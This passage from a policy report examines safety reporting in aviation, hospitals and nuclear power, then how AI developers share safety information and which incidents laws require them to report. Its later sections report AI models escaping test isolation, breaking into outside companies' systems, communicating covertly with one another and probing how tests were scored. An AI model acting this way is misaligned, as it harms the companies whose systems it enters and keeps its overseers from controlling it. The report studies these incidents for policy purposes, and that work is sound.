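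The tracking data also showed that 49 percent of helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded its altitude limits at least once. Written reports had described the same problem, along with poor radio communication and the difficulty of one controller doing two jobs. All three resembled the circumstances of the accident.

Six weeks after the crash, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy announced that there had been 15,214 close encounters between October 2021 and December 2024. According to FlightGlobal, she said the data came from "a voluntary safety reporting system that FAA could have used any time". But that total almost exactly matches ARIA's automatic tracking of 390 encounters a month, which comes to 15,210 over 39 months. The FAA had counted the encounters automatically, not through reports from pilots and controllers, and had not used the counts to see how dangerous the route was.

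Gizmodo reports that 85 of the encounters were serious and that the FAA had reviewed near-collisions case by case. An official reading about a single encounter might reasonably conclude that the pilots had seen each other and avoided a collision. Only someone who added up the encounters would notice that the airport was relying on pilots to do this hundreds of times a month. The agencies also had no standard definition of a close encounter, and early estimates from ASIAS conflicted with later ones.

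The organizations that needed the data often could not see it. Helicopter operators did not know when one of their aircraft had triggered a collision warning in an airliner. The Army's safety system had no records of near misses around the airport, and its helicopters had no equivalent of FOQA, so commanders did not know that crews were flying above the altitude limits. FAA guidance required airlines to share information about hazards with outsiders but did not require the FAA's own air traffic organization to do so.

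A group concerned with helicopters at the airport had proposed changes to Route 4, but the FAA did not adopt them. Investigators also found that staff in the air traffic organization feared retaliation if they raised safety problems, even though the FAA had long run a confidential reporting program for controllers. The NTSB's statement of probable cause included the FAA's failure to review routes and available data and to act on recommendations (AIN, 2026).

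The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Ryan's *NTSB* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the board considered 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* reported that a federal audit had found a similar weakness, concluding that the FAA "lacks an integrated approach" to analyzing runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission.

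### Why reports cannot measure how often something happens

The number of reports depends on how many events happen and on how often people report them. If *N* events happen and people report a share *p* of them, the number of reports is

*R* = *N* × *p*

An analyst cannot work out *N* from *R* alone. For example, if reports of wrong turns at an airport rise from 200 one year to 300 the next, at least three explanations fit.

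| | Wrong turns | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, more danger | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |
| Second year, more reporting | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |
| Second year, less danger | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |

The Washington collision offers an unusual chance to estimate *p* because ARIA recorded encounters whether or not anyone reported them. It recorded about 4,680 a year, while people filed about 18 reports a year, which puts *p* at about 0.4 percent. But the estimate depends on what counts as an event, and many of those encounters were probably routine. PDARS recorded about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet, and if all the reports were about those, *p* was about 27 percent.

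The share also varies from person to person. Pilots have more reason to file within 10 days and qualify for the waiver when they think a controller saw their mistake. Pilots can't report a helicopter they never noticed. Several people may also report the same event. In 2025 the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs ASAP programs for charter operators, received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events. NASA doesn't verify the reports it receives, so some may be wrong.

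The Air Charter Safety Foundation's reports had fallen that year. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* described the decline as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, but the Foundation also planned to check whether its members were suffering from "Reporting Fatigue". Earlier in the year, it had acknowledged that employees might be taking part less. AIN (2025) thought this could be the more likely explanation, because reports to NASA remained high, averaging 11,000 a month. That comparison is suggestive at best, since NASA's total covers all of aviation and consists mostly of reports that airlines forward.

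The reports are still useful for finding hazards. One report from a pilot who couldn't see a painted X in the rain is reason enough to inspect it, and the pilot can describe details that a radar track doesn't show, such as which light was misleading. But to find out whether its larger X had worked, the airport would have to count wrong turns on its ground radar, because a fall in reports might only mean that pilots had stopped bothering to file them.

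## Why people and firms report or stay silent

Filing a safety report costs a pilot half an hour and carries a small risk that the wrong person will read it. In return, the pilot may escape a penalty and help to get a hazard fixed. A person or company gains by reporting if

*P* + *V* > *E* + *q* × *C*

Here *P* is the value of any protection from penalty that comes with reporting, and *V* is the value of the resulting fix to the reporter. *E* is the effort of reporting, *q* is the chance of exposure, and *C* is the harm exposure would cause.

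### A pilot and a company

All the figures in these two examples are invented. A pilot has flown at the wrong altitude and thinks there is a one in ten chance that a controller noticed. A suspension would cost $20,000 in pay, so the ASRS penalty waiver is worth $2,000. The pilot values a clearer chart at $50 and the time spent filing a report at $50. Exposure would cost $50,000, but the pilot trusts NASA and puts the chance of it at one in a thousand, so the expected cost is another $50. In total, filing brings the pilot $2,050 and costs $100.

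Without the waiver, filing brings only $50, and the pilot files only out of concern for other people. If the report also had to go to the FAA, the chance of a suspension might rise to one in two, making the expected cost $10,000. Few pilots care enough about a chart to accept that cost, which is consistent with the FAA's failure to attract reports in 1975.

Now suppose an AI developer finds that a faulty update switched off one of its model's safeguards for two weeks. It has already repaired the fault and is deciding whether to tell other developers. No waiver applies, so *P* is zero. The developer estimates *V* at $200,000, mostly from the reports it hopes to get in return, and *E* at $50,000, to cover staff and lawyers.

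| Who might get the report | Expected cost without protection | Expected cost with protection |
|---|---|---|
| A rival, which tells customers | 10% × $2 million = $200,000 | 1% × $2 million = $20,000 |
| A regulator, which imposes a fine | 5% × $10 million = $500,000 | Nothing, because of immunity |
| A plaintiff, who sues | 2% × $50 million = $1 million | 0.1% × $50 million = $50,000 |
| Total | $1.7 million | $70,000 |

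With all three protections, reporting costs the developer $120,000 in effort and risk and gains it $200,000, so it reports. If any one protection is missing, it stays silent. Even the least costly gap, which lets a rival identify the sender, raises the total cost to $300,000. A company therefore needs more kinds of protection than a pilot does, and it may still stay silent if a law closes only one gap.

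### What each design feature changes

| Feature | Effect on the decision | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Raises *P* if the authority may find out anyway, and lowers *C* if it reads the report | Does not bind employers, customers or other authorities |
| Confidentiality | Lowers *q* | Weak when only a few people could have written the report |
| Independent recipient | Lowers the chance that the report reaches someone who can punish | The recipient usually cannot order a fix |
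| Feedback | Raises *V* by showing reporters what changed | Somebody has to act on the reports first |
| Reciprocity | Raises *V* by bringing in other members' reports | Fails if silent members can free ride on those reports |

Immunity encourages filing only if people lose it by not filing.

Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) draws on research by Ethan Burris of the University of Texas, who found that employees keep quiet mainly because of fear and futility. In the inequality, fear corresponds to a large *q* × *C* and futility to a small *V*. They need different remedies, since a law that keeps reports out of court can reduce fear but doesn't help a nurse whose last six reports went unanswered.

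### What hospitals missed

American hospitals provide an example outside aviation and cybersecurity. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital send accounts of harm and near misses to a patient safety organization (PSO), which analyzes them and advises its members. With limited exceptions, plaintiffs cannot obtain material the hospital prepared for the PSO and sent to it, but this protection does not cover the patient's medical record.

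The Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much harm hospitals detect. Both times, its reviewers looked for harm in medical records rather than in reports, so they could estimate the share of events that went unreported, which aviation analysts can rarely do. For the first review, nurses and medical coders screened the records of a random sample of Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65. Physicians then examined 420 cases and identified 302 instances of harm, and HHS OIG asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded each one.

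| | 2012 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 780, discharged in October 2008 | 770, discharged in October 2018 |
| Events with a hospital response | 293 | 266 |
| What counted as capture | A record in an incident reporting system | A record there or in another surveillance system |
| Captured | 40 events, or 14% | 94 events, or about 35% |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |
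| Investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Result | 5 policy changes | 11 improvements, such as staff training |

The 2012 figures come from HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Most of the 2025 figures come from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

Neither review is a clean test of the 2005 act. The first covers harm that took place just before the government published the final rules for PSOs in November 2008. The protection had been in force for years by the time of the second, but hospitals had found most of the events they captured by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. The improvement therefore shows better detection and is little evidence of whether staff had become more willing to report.

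In the first review, every hospital had a reporting system, yet staff reported only 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. They did not report four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood thinners. They reported every fall but only 1 of 17 problems with catheters. Administrators said staff had probably not seen 62 percent of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error. Another 25 percent were of a kind that staff usually reported, and administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report them. These explanations came from managers, who may not know how much their staff fear them.

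The second review similarly found that staff had not considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm. Futility, which Lean Blog sees in these findings, seems to be only part of the explanation. A nurse who regards an infection as a normal complication never considers whether reporting it would be dangerous or pointless. The inequality applies only once somebody recognizes something to report. A clear list of examples may do more to help staff recognize these events than another legal protection would, and none of the 34 hospitals where HHS OIG interviewed administrators for the first review had a list of events that staff must report.

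Fear matters more when the reports leave the hospital. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* found in a 2019 survey that over half of general hospitals worked with a PSO, and that 80 percent of those said its feedback had helped prevent harm. PSOs can also pass reports to a national database, but HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that only 3 of 44 PSOs that worked with hospitals did so in 2022. The database received about 200,000 reports that year, while one PSO said it collects 500,000 a year.

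Some hospitals feared that the department would share the data with the agency that runs Medicare, which could punish them. State courts have also disagreed about what the act protects. Hospitals had little to gain from contributing, because the database mostly produced trends that were too general to act on. The small number of contributors is unsurprising, since *q* looked high and *V* looked low.

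### Frequency, candor and use

A hospital could collect twice as many reports of falls and still learn nothing about fatal bleeding. The number of reports also does not show whether people left out embarrassing details.

Protection from penalties and an easy form mainly affect how often people report. A pilot may get the ASRS waiver with a vague report as easily as with a frank one. How frank people are depends more on *q* × *C*, because details can identify the author and help a plaintiff.

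Suppose the developer with the faulty update can send either a two-line notice or a full account admitting that managers skipped a test to meet a launch date. Other developers would learn far more from the full account. But if it raises the chance of reaching a plaintiff from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the expected cost rises from $50,000 to $500,000. The developer therefore sends the notice, and the sharing program's count of reports rises even though other developers learn little. Follow-up calls, like those NASA makes to pilots, can partly make up for such vagueness.

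Frequent and candid reports do little good if nobody uses them, as the FAA's handling of helicopter traffic near Washington showed. Ignoring reports also discourages people from filing more. If a useful change is worth $100 to a nurse and the form takes $10 of his time, at least one report in ten must lead to a change for reporting to be worth his time. In the 2012 review, 5 of the 40 reported events, or one in eight, led to new policies, which is just above that threshold. A hospital can make those odds look better to staff, at almost no cost, by telling them about each change it makes.

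### Inspection by peers in nuclear power

The nuclear industry relied less on people coming forward. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. That December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experts to look for problems. Bill Lee, president of Duke Power, said the accident had taught utilities that they were all "held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us", as quoted in NEI Insight (1999).

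The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked in about 2010. Every two years, a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks preparing and two weeks at the site. INPO then shared useful lessons with all its members, without naming the site.

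INPO also graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president read the grades aloud to the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged highly rated plants less. It also required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, so a utility could not easily leave.

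Inspections encourage reporting because a manager who expects visiting engineers to find a fault has good reason to mention it first. The engineers know where to look, since many of them run similar plants.

INPO showed its strength at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. From 1984, its inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO found the company's response inadequate and kept sending inspectors and letters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, eventually ordered a shutdown. An INPO panel then condemned the company's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs.

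INPO's chief executive told the oil spill commission that the average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and that workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but federal regulators and insurers also inspected the plants, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Utility executives gave the most credit to the involvement of chief executives, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

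The nuclear industry's model may not transfer easily to industries with more direct competition. Nuclear plants used a small number of known designs, while oil companies worried that inspectors from rival firms would see proprietary technology. The oil spill commission added that oil executives would need assurance that a joint safety effort would not lead to antitrust claims.

### Confidentiality and accountability

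Confidential systems can shelter people who deserve punishment. Experts at a patient safety group told HHS OIG that hospitals may be sending accounts of harm to a PSO just to keep them from patients and families. HHS OIG did not establish whether this happens, but hospitals have an incentive to do it. INPO kept its grades of nuclear plants secret, so people living near a badly run plant did not learn its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, asked whether a body funded by the industry can judge it impartially. Secrecy also prevents customers from choosing the safer company, which removes one pressure on companies to be safe.

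The usual reply is that mandatory reporting can run alongside confidential reporting. A hospital would have to tell the state that a patient had died after a delayed operation, while the surgeon's frank account of the delay would go to a patient safety organization (PSO). The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) similarly told the federal regulator about serious problems at particular plants, and the regulator did its own inspections. Executives responsible for the Peach Bottom plant lost their jobs even though INPO's ratings were confidential.

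This reply is sound in principle, but hospitals have often failed to follow mandatory reporting rules. In October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia required hospitals to report certain kinds of harm, and Medicare required them to report some infections. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that 15 of the 94 harm events that hospitals had captured fell under these rules, and that hospitals had reported only 5 of them. They had reported only one of the eight events that states required them to report, and two of the seven unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. Some of the failures were probably honest mistakes. One hospital did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, though the records showed otherwise.

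A duty to report works only if someone checks for unreported events. If reporting an event exposes a hospital to $50,000 in expected legal costs and the fine for hiding it is $500,000, the hospital gains by hiding it unless inspectors catch more than one case in ten. To catch that many, inspectors need an independent record to compare with the reports, such as the medical files HHS OIG used.

Running both systems also takes effort. Hospitals already send Medicare data on falls, which Medicare uses to adjust their payments, but one PSO said it needs different data to learn how to prevent falls. Another said the burden of reporting limits what it can collect. A single form for the basic facts would save time, provided the staff's explanations went only to the PSO.

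## How AI developers share safety information now

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange warnings about dangerous AI through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they support. SpaceXAI and startups do not belong to it, according to Just Security, so they may never hear of a jailbreak that also works on their own models.

### What the members may share

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, which the Forum made public in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information, as the Forum defines them.

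| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to reach or manipulate a model without permission | Likely attackers, methods of attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, hacking, acting autonomously |

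The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, designing safety tests and preparing for incidents. A company that receives a set of dangerous prompts may train its model to refuse them, but it may not use them to improve the model's ability in chemistry.

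The Forum has not published the route a notice takes, but under its rules a typical case might begin when Developer A finds a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a chemical weapon. Developer A would confirm that the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, remove anything about its business plans from the notice, and send it through the Forum's confidential channel. Developer B would then try the jailbreak on its own model, fix the weakness, and add the prompt to its regular tests. The Forum has not disclosed whether every member gets every notice, how fast notices arrive, whether its staff can hide the sender's identity, or whether Developer B has to tell Developer A what it found.

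In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that can serve harmless or harmful purposes. In May, it called the first year's results promising and credited the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms. However, the Forum was judging its own work, and it gave no example of a flaw that one company repaired because another had warned it. It also has not published a count of notices. A count alone would prove little, as the government's automated exchange for cyber threats showed, but the Forum could publish how many members contributed and how many notices led to a repair without revealing any flaws.

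The three categories suit discoveries about attackers and models better than accounts of a company's own mistakes. If an engineer leaves a test environment connected to the internet and a model gets out, the model's behavior might count as a capability of concern, but it is less clear where the engineer's error belongs. The Forum recognizes the need to share such mistakes in principle. It argued in May that voluntary channels are generally a better place for near misses than mandatory reports.

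### The AI-ISAC and the government institutes

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. It assigned this to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. Cybersecurity Dive notes that this would be the first such center for a technology rather than a sector. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, said that a draft plan was circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline. The center does not appear to have launched since.

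Part of the delay came from uncertainty about what the center would add. Officials did not want to duplicate what companies might already have built, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In June, Chris Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He is probably right about speed, but he runs one of those channels, and strengthening it would not help companies that cannot join.

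CISA's position has also weakened. In November, Geller reported that the agency had been absent from public discussions of the White House's SI Force (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). The task force met on November 12 and discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but it adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes (*AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on dates for hiring auditors, forming safety teams and reviewing compliance. None of the five dated commitments listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) requires a company to tell its rivals about an incident.

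On July 14, the White House announced a related project, GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that would use frontier AI to find software flaws in critical infrastructure and coordinate repairs (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). By August 14, CISA had narrowed it to sorting reports and removing duplicates before they reach an older platform. An AI-ISAC would face two problems that Faegre Drinker (2026) says commentators raised about GOLD EAGLE. They doubted whether the older platform's staff could handle the number of reports AI would generate, and they feared that a single store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

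CAISI hears from developers through voluntary arrangements with individual companies. It also leads a group on national security testing that had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Because CAISI can see several companies' models and sells none, it is well placed to pass on a warning without naming the source. How often it does so is not public. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, publishes some of its findings, including tests of the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so rival developers learn of them at the same time as the public.

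Developers that brief an agency also take a legal risk. Meserole asked for clear rules on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered. The Department of Homeland Security recently revived a council where industry and government discuss threats to infrastructure, but without the earlier version's liability protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

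### What the law makes developers report

Three laws require developers to tell a government about serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of the largest models since August 2025.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
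| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 | A yearly report from the responsible office | Nothing automatically, since officials must protect confidential information |

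The New York deadline and revenue threshold come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). In Europe, a voluntary code of practice from 2025, which Meta declined to sign, specifies the reporting deadlines. Developers that signed it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

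The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's law covers four events, and New York's definition is similar:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
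- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Suppose a model breaks into another company during a test, copies some files and hurts nobody. The first three items do not apply, but the fourth might if the model hid its actions. If the model simply used a connection left open, the developer could reasonably conclude that there is nothing to report. The EU's code covers this case more directly because it lists cybersecurity breaches, although the developer would still have to decide whether this one was serious.

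Mandatory reports also go to officials, not to other developers. A rival might learn of an incident reported in California from the yearly summary, many months after it could have used the warning.

The two kinds of reporting can interfere with each other. The Forum warned in May that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange exposes them to reporting duties. Suppose developer A discovers a theft of weights on March 1 and warns the other members on March 3. Any California deadline would run from the discovery, so the warning would not create a duty. But it would prove that A knew by March 3, and A's lawyers might want to decide whether to report the theft before anyone warns a rival. A law could reduce this problem by barring officials from using the warning as evidence, much as the FAA promises not to use pilots' reports to NASA.

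### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests. According to EconoTimes, they compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which published its own account of the intrusion. On August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This suggests there were warning signs before the models reached Hugging Face.

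METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the incident and published its findings in August. It found that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and seemed mainly to be seeking information about how the test was scored. Any developer running similar tests could check for both behaviors. A private notice in July would have let developers check weeks earlier, but no such notice appears in published accounts of the incident. Judging by what Chris Lehane said in September, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together on safety by about August, so they may have discussed the incident.

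Other companies soon disclosed incidents of their own. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explained that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. British government testers reported a separate case. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

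The order of events suggests that one disclosure prompted the next. OpenAI's disclosure may have led the others to search their own records, or made it easier for them to admit something they already knew. Either effect would be a benefit of going public, since a notice shared only within the Forum would not have reached outside testers or smaller developers.

These cases are still weak evidence of how candid developers are in general. Each break-in had a victim outside the company with its own records and good reason to complain, so the developer would have taken a risk by staying silent. When a developer stops a model at the last internal barrier, only the developer knows, so outsiders cannot tell how many such near misses the four companies have not disclosed.

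Disclosure also did not protect OpenAI from a lawsuit. California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the attack, so the suit does not show that disclosing it was a mistake. But the suit may make lawyers at other developers more reluctant to disclose incidents that nobody else has noticed.

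### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects internet traffic. This case was different because neither company had done anything wrong. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

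The National Security Agency (NSA) then shared the news with Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). On December 2, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to newer, quantum-resistant encryption, and eight technology companies backed the call. The Financial Times reported the AI companies' role the next day, and the companies confirmed it two days later.

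Anthropic and OpenAI have not said when each learned of the other's discovery. Since both reported to the government, officials could have connected the two reports without either company contacting its rival. The companies also withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have good reasons to keep the methods secret while the world changes its encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish that change on their own systems only in the first half of 2027. But without the dates, outsiders cannot check how promptly the companies reported.

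Anthropic was much more open in July, when it described two other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them gave attackers little. The contrast suggests a sensible rule of thumb, that companies publish harmless findings and take the rest to someone who can organize a repair.

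The partial secrecy made the danger hard to judge. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which even security experts struggled to do so. Anthropic had announced an unrelated theoretical attack on Monday. On Wednesday the NSA called for urgent upgrades, while a separate government statement denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged. A closed channel to banks and software makers, with the ISACs' rules on who may pass information along, might have reduced their guesswork, but it would also have shared the secret with many more people.

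### Beside the ISACs and aviation

In September, Lehane defended OpenAI's work with its rivals by comparing it to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The comparison is somewhat generous to the AI industry, because AI developers have only some of the protections that aviation offers people who report safety problems.

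| | Recipient | Immunity | De-identification | Feedback | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACs | Usually a body run by its members | For cyber threat data, under the 2015 act | Analysts remove names | Warnings, and replies from other members | Many firms in each sector |
| ASRS | NASA, which cannot punish | Waiver for many inadvertent violations | NASA removes names and destroys originals | Alerts and a public database | Anyone working in US aviation |
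| Frontier Model Forum | Nonprofit supported by its members | For cyber threat data only | Method not public | Guidance and test data | Six companies |
| CAISI | Government body that cannot fine | For cyber threat data only | Officials know the source | Varies by company | Developers that agree to it |
| Incident-reporting laws | State agencies or the EU's AI Office | None for the incident itself | California leaves names out of its summary | Little for other developers | Developers above a legal threshold |

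The largest gap is in legal immunity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which may lapse on December 11, does not cover a developer's account of how its own model escaped. The Frontier Model Forum is the closest equivalent to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), but it has at most a tenth as many members as one would expect of an ISAC in banking or health care. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) resembles NASA, which receives aviation safety reports, in that it has no power to fine a developer, but it belongs to a government that can harm a company in other ways.

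The two systems also differ in who sends the reports. NASA receives them from individual pilots and mechanics, whose employers may never know. The Forum's members share information as companies, so managers and lawyers can stop a report. California requires its emergency office to accept reports of critical incidents from the public, and large developers must give staff who work on such risks an anonymous internal channel. But neither reporting channel is designed to collect ordinary mistakes and send the lessons to other companies.

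### Five possible senders

Removing the sender's name does little to hide the sender in a group of six. A member that receives an anonymous notice knows it came from one of the other five, so a blind guess is right 20 percent of the time. If the notice concerns an ability that only two of them could plausibly have reached, the chance rises to 50 percent.

The content of an anonymous report often reveals which company submitted it. A recipient can try a reported jailbreak on every rival's public model, and if it works on only one, that model's developer is the likely source. A report about an unreleased model becomes easier to trace if one member postpones a launch the following week. Aviation reports are easier to anonymize because thousands of pilots could still have written one after NASA replaces the airport's name with "ZZZ".

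Admitting more developers would help with blind guesses but increase the risk of a leak. Suppose each recipient has a 2 percent chance of leaking a notice, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 percent with six members, and 1 − 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 32 percent with twenty

The Forum could instead release notices in batches. If members sent two a month, a batch of four would take two months to fill, and a jailbreak would stay usable in the meantime. The Forum could act faster by passing on only an instruction to test for a certain weakness, which works for a jailbreak or a dangerous ability.

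Anonymity does not work for an account of a mistake, because the details that make the account useful also identify its author, as they do in banking. People who have moved between these few companies would probably recognize the team. A developer that shares such an account should assume that its rivals will know who wrote it. The developer's protection then has to come from rules on what readers may do with the account, but the Forum's rules bind only its members, not a regulator or plaintiff who obtains a copy.
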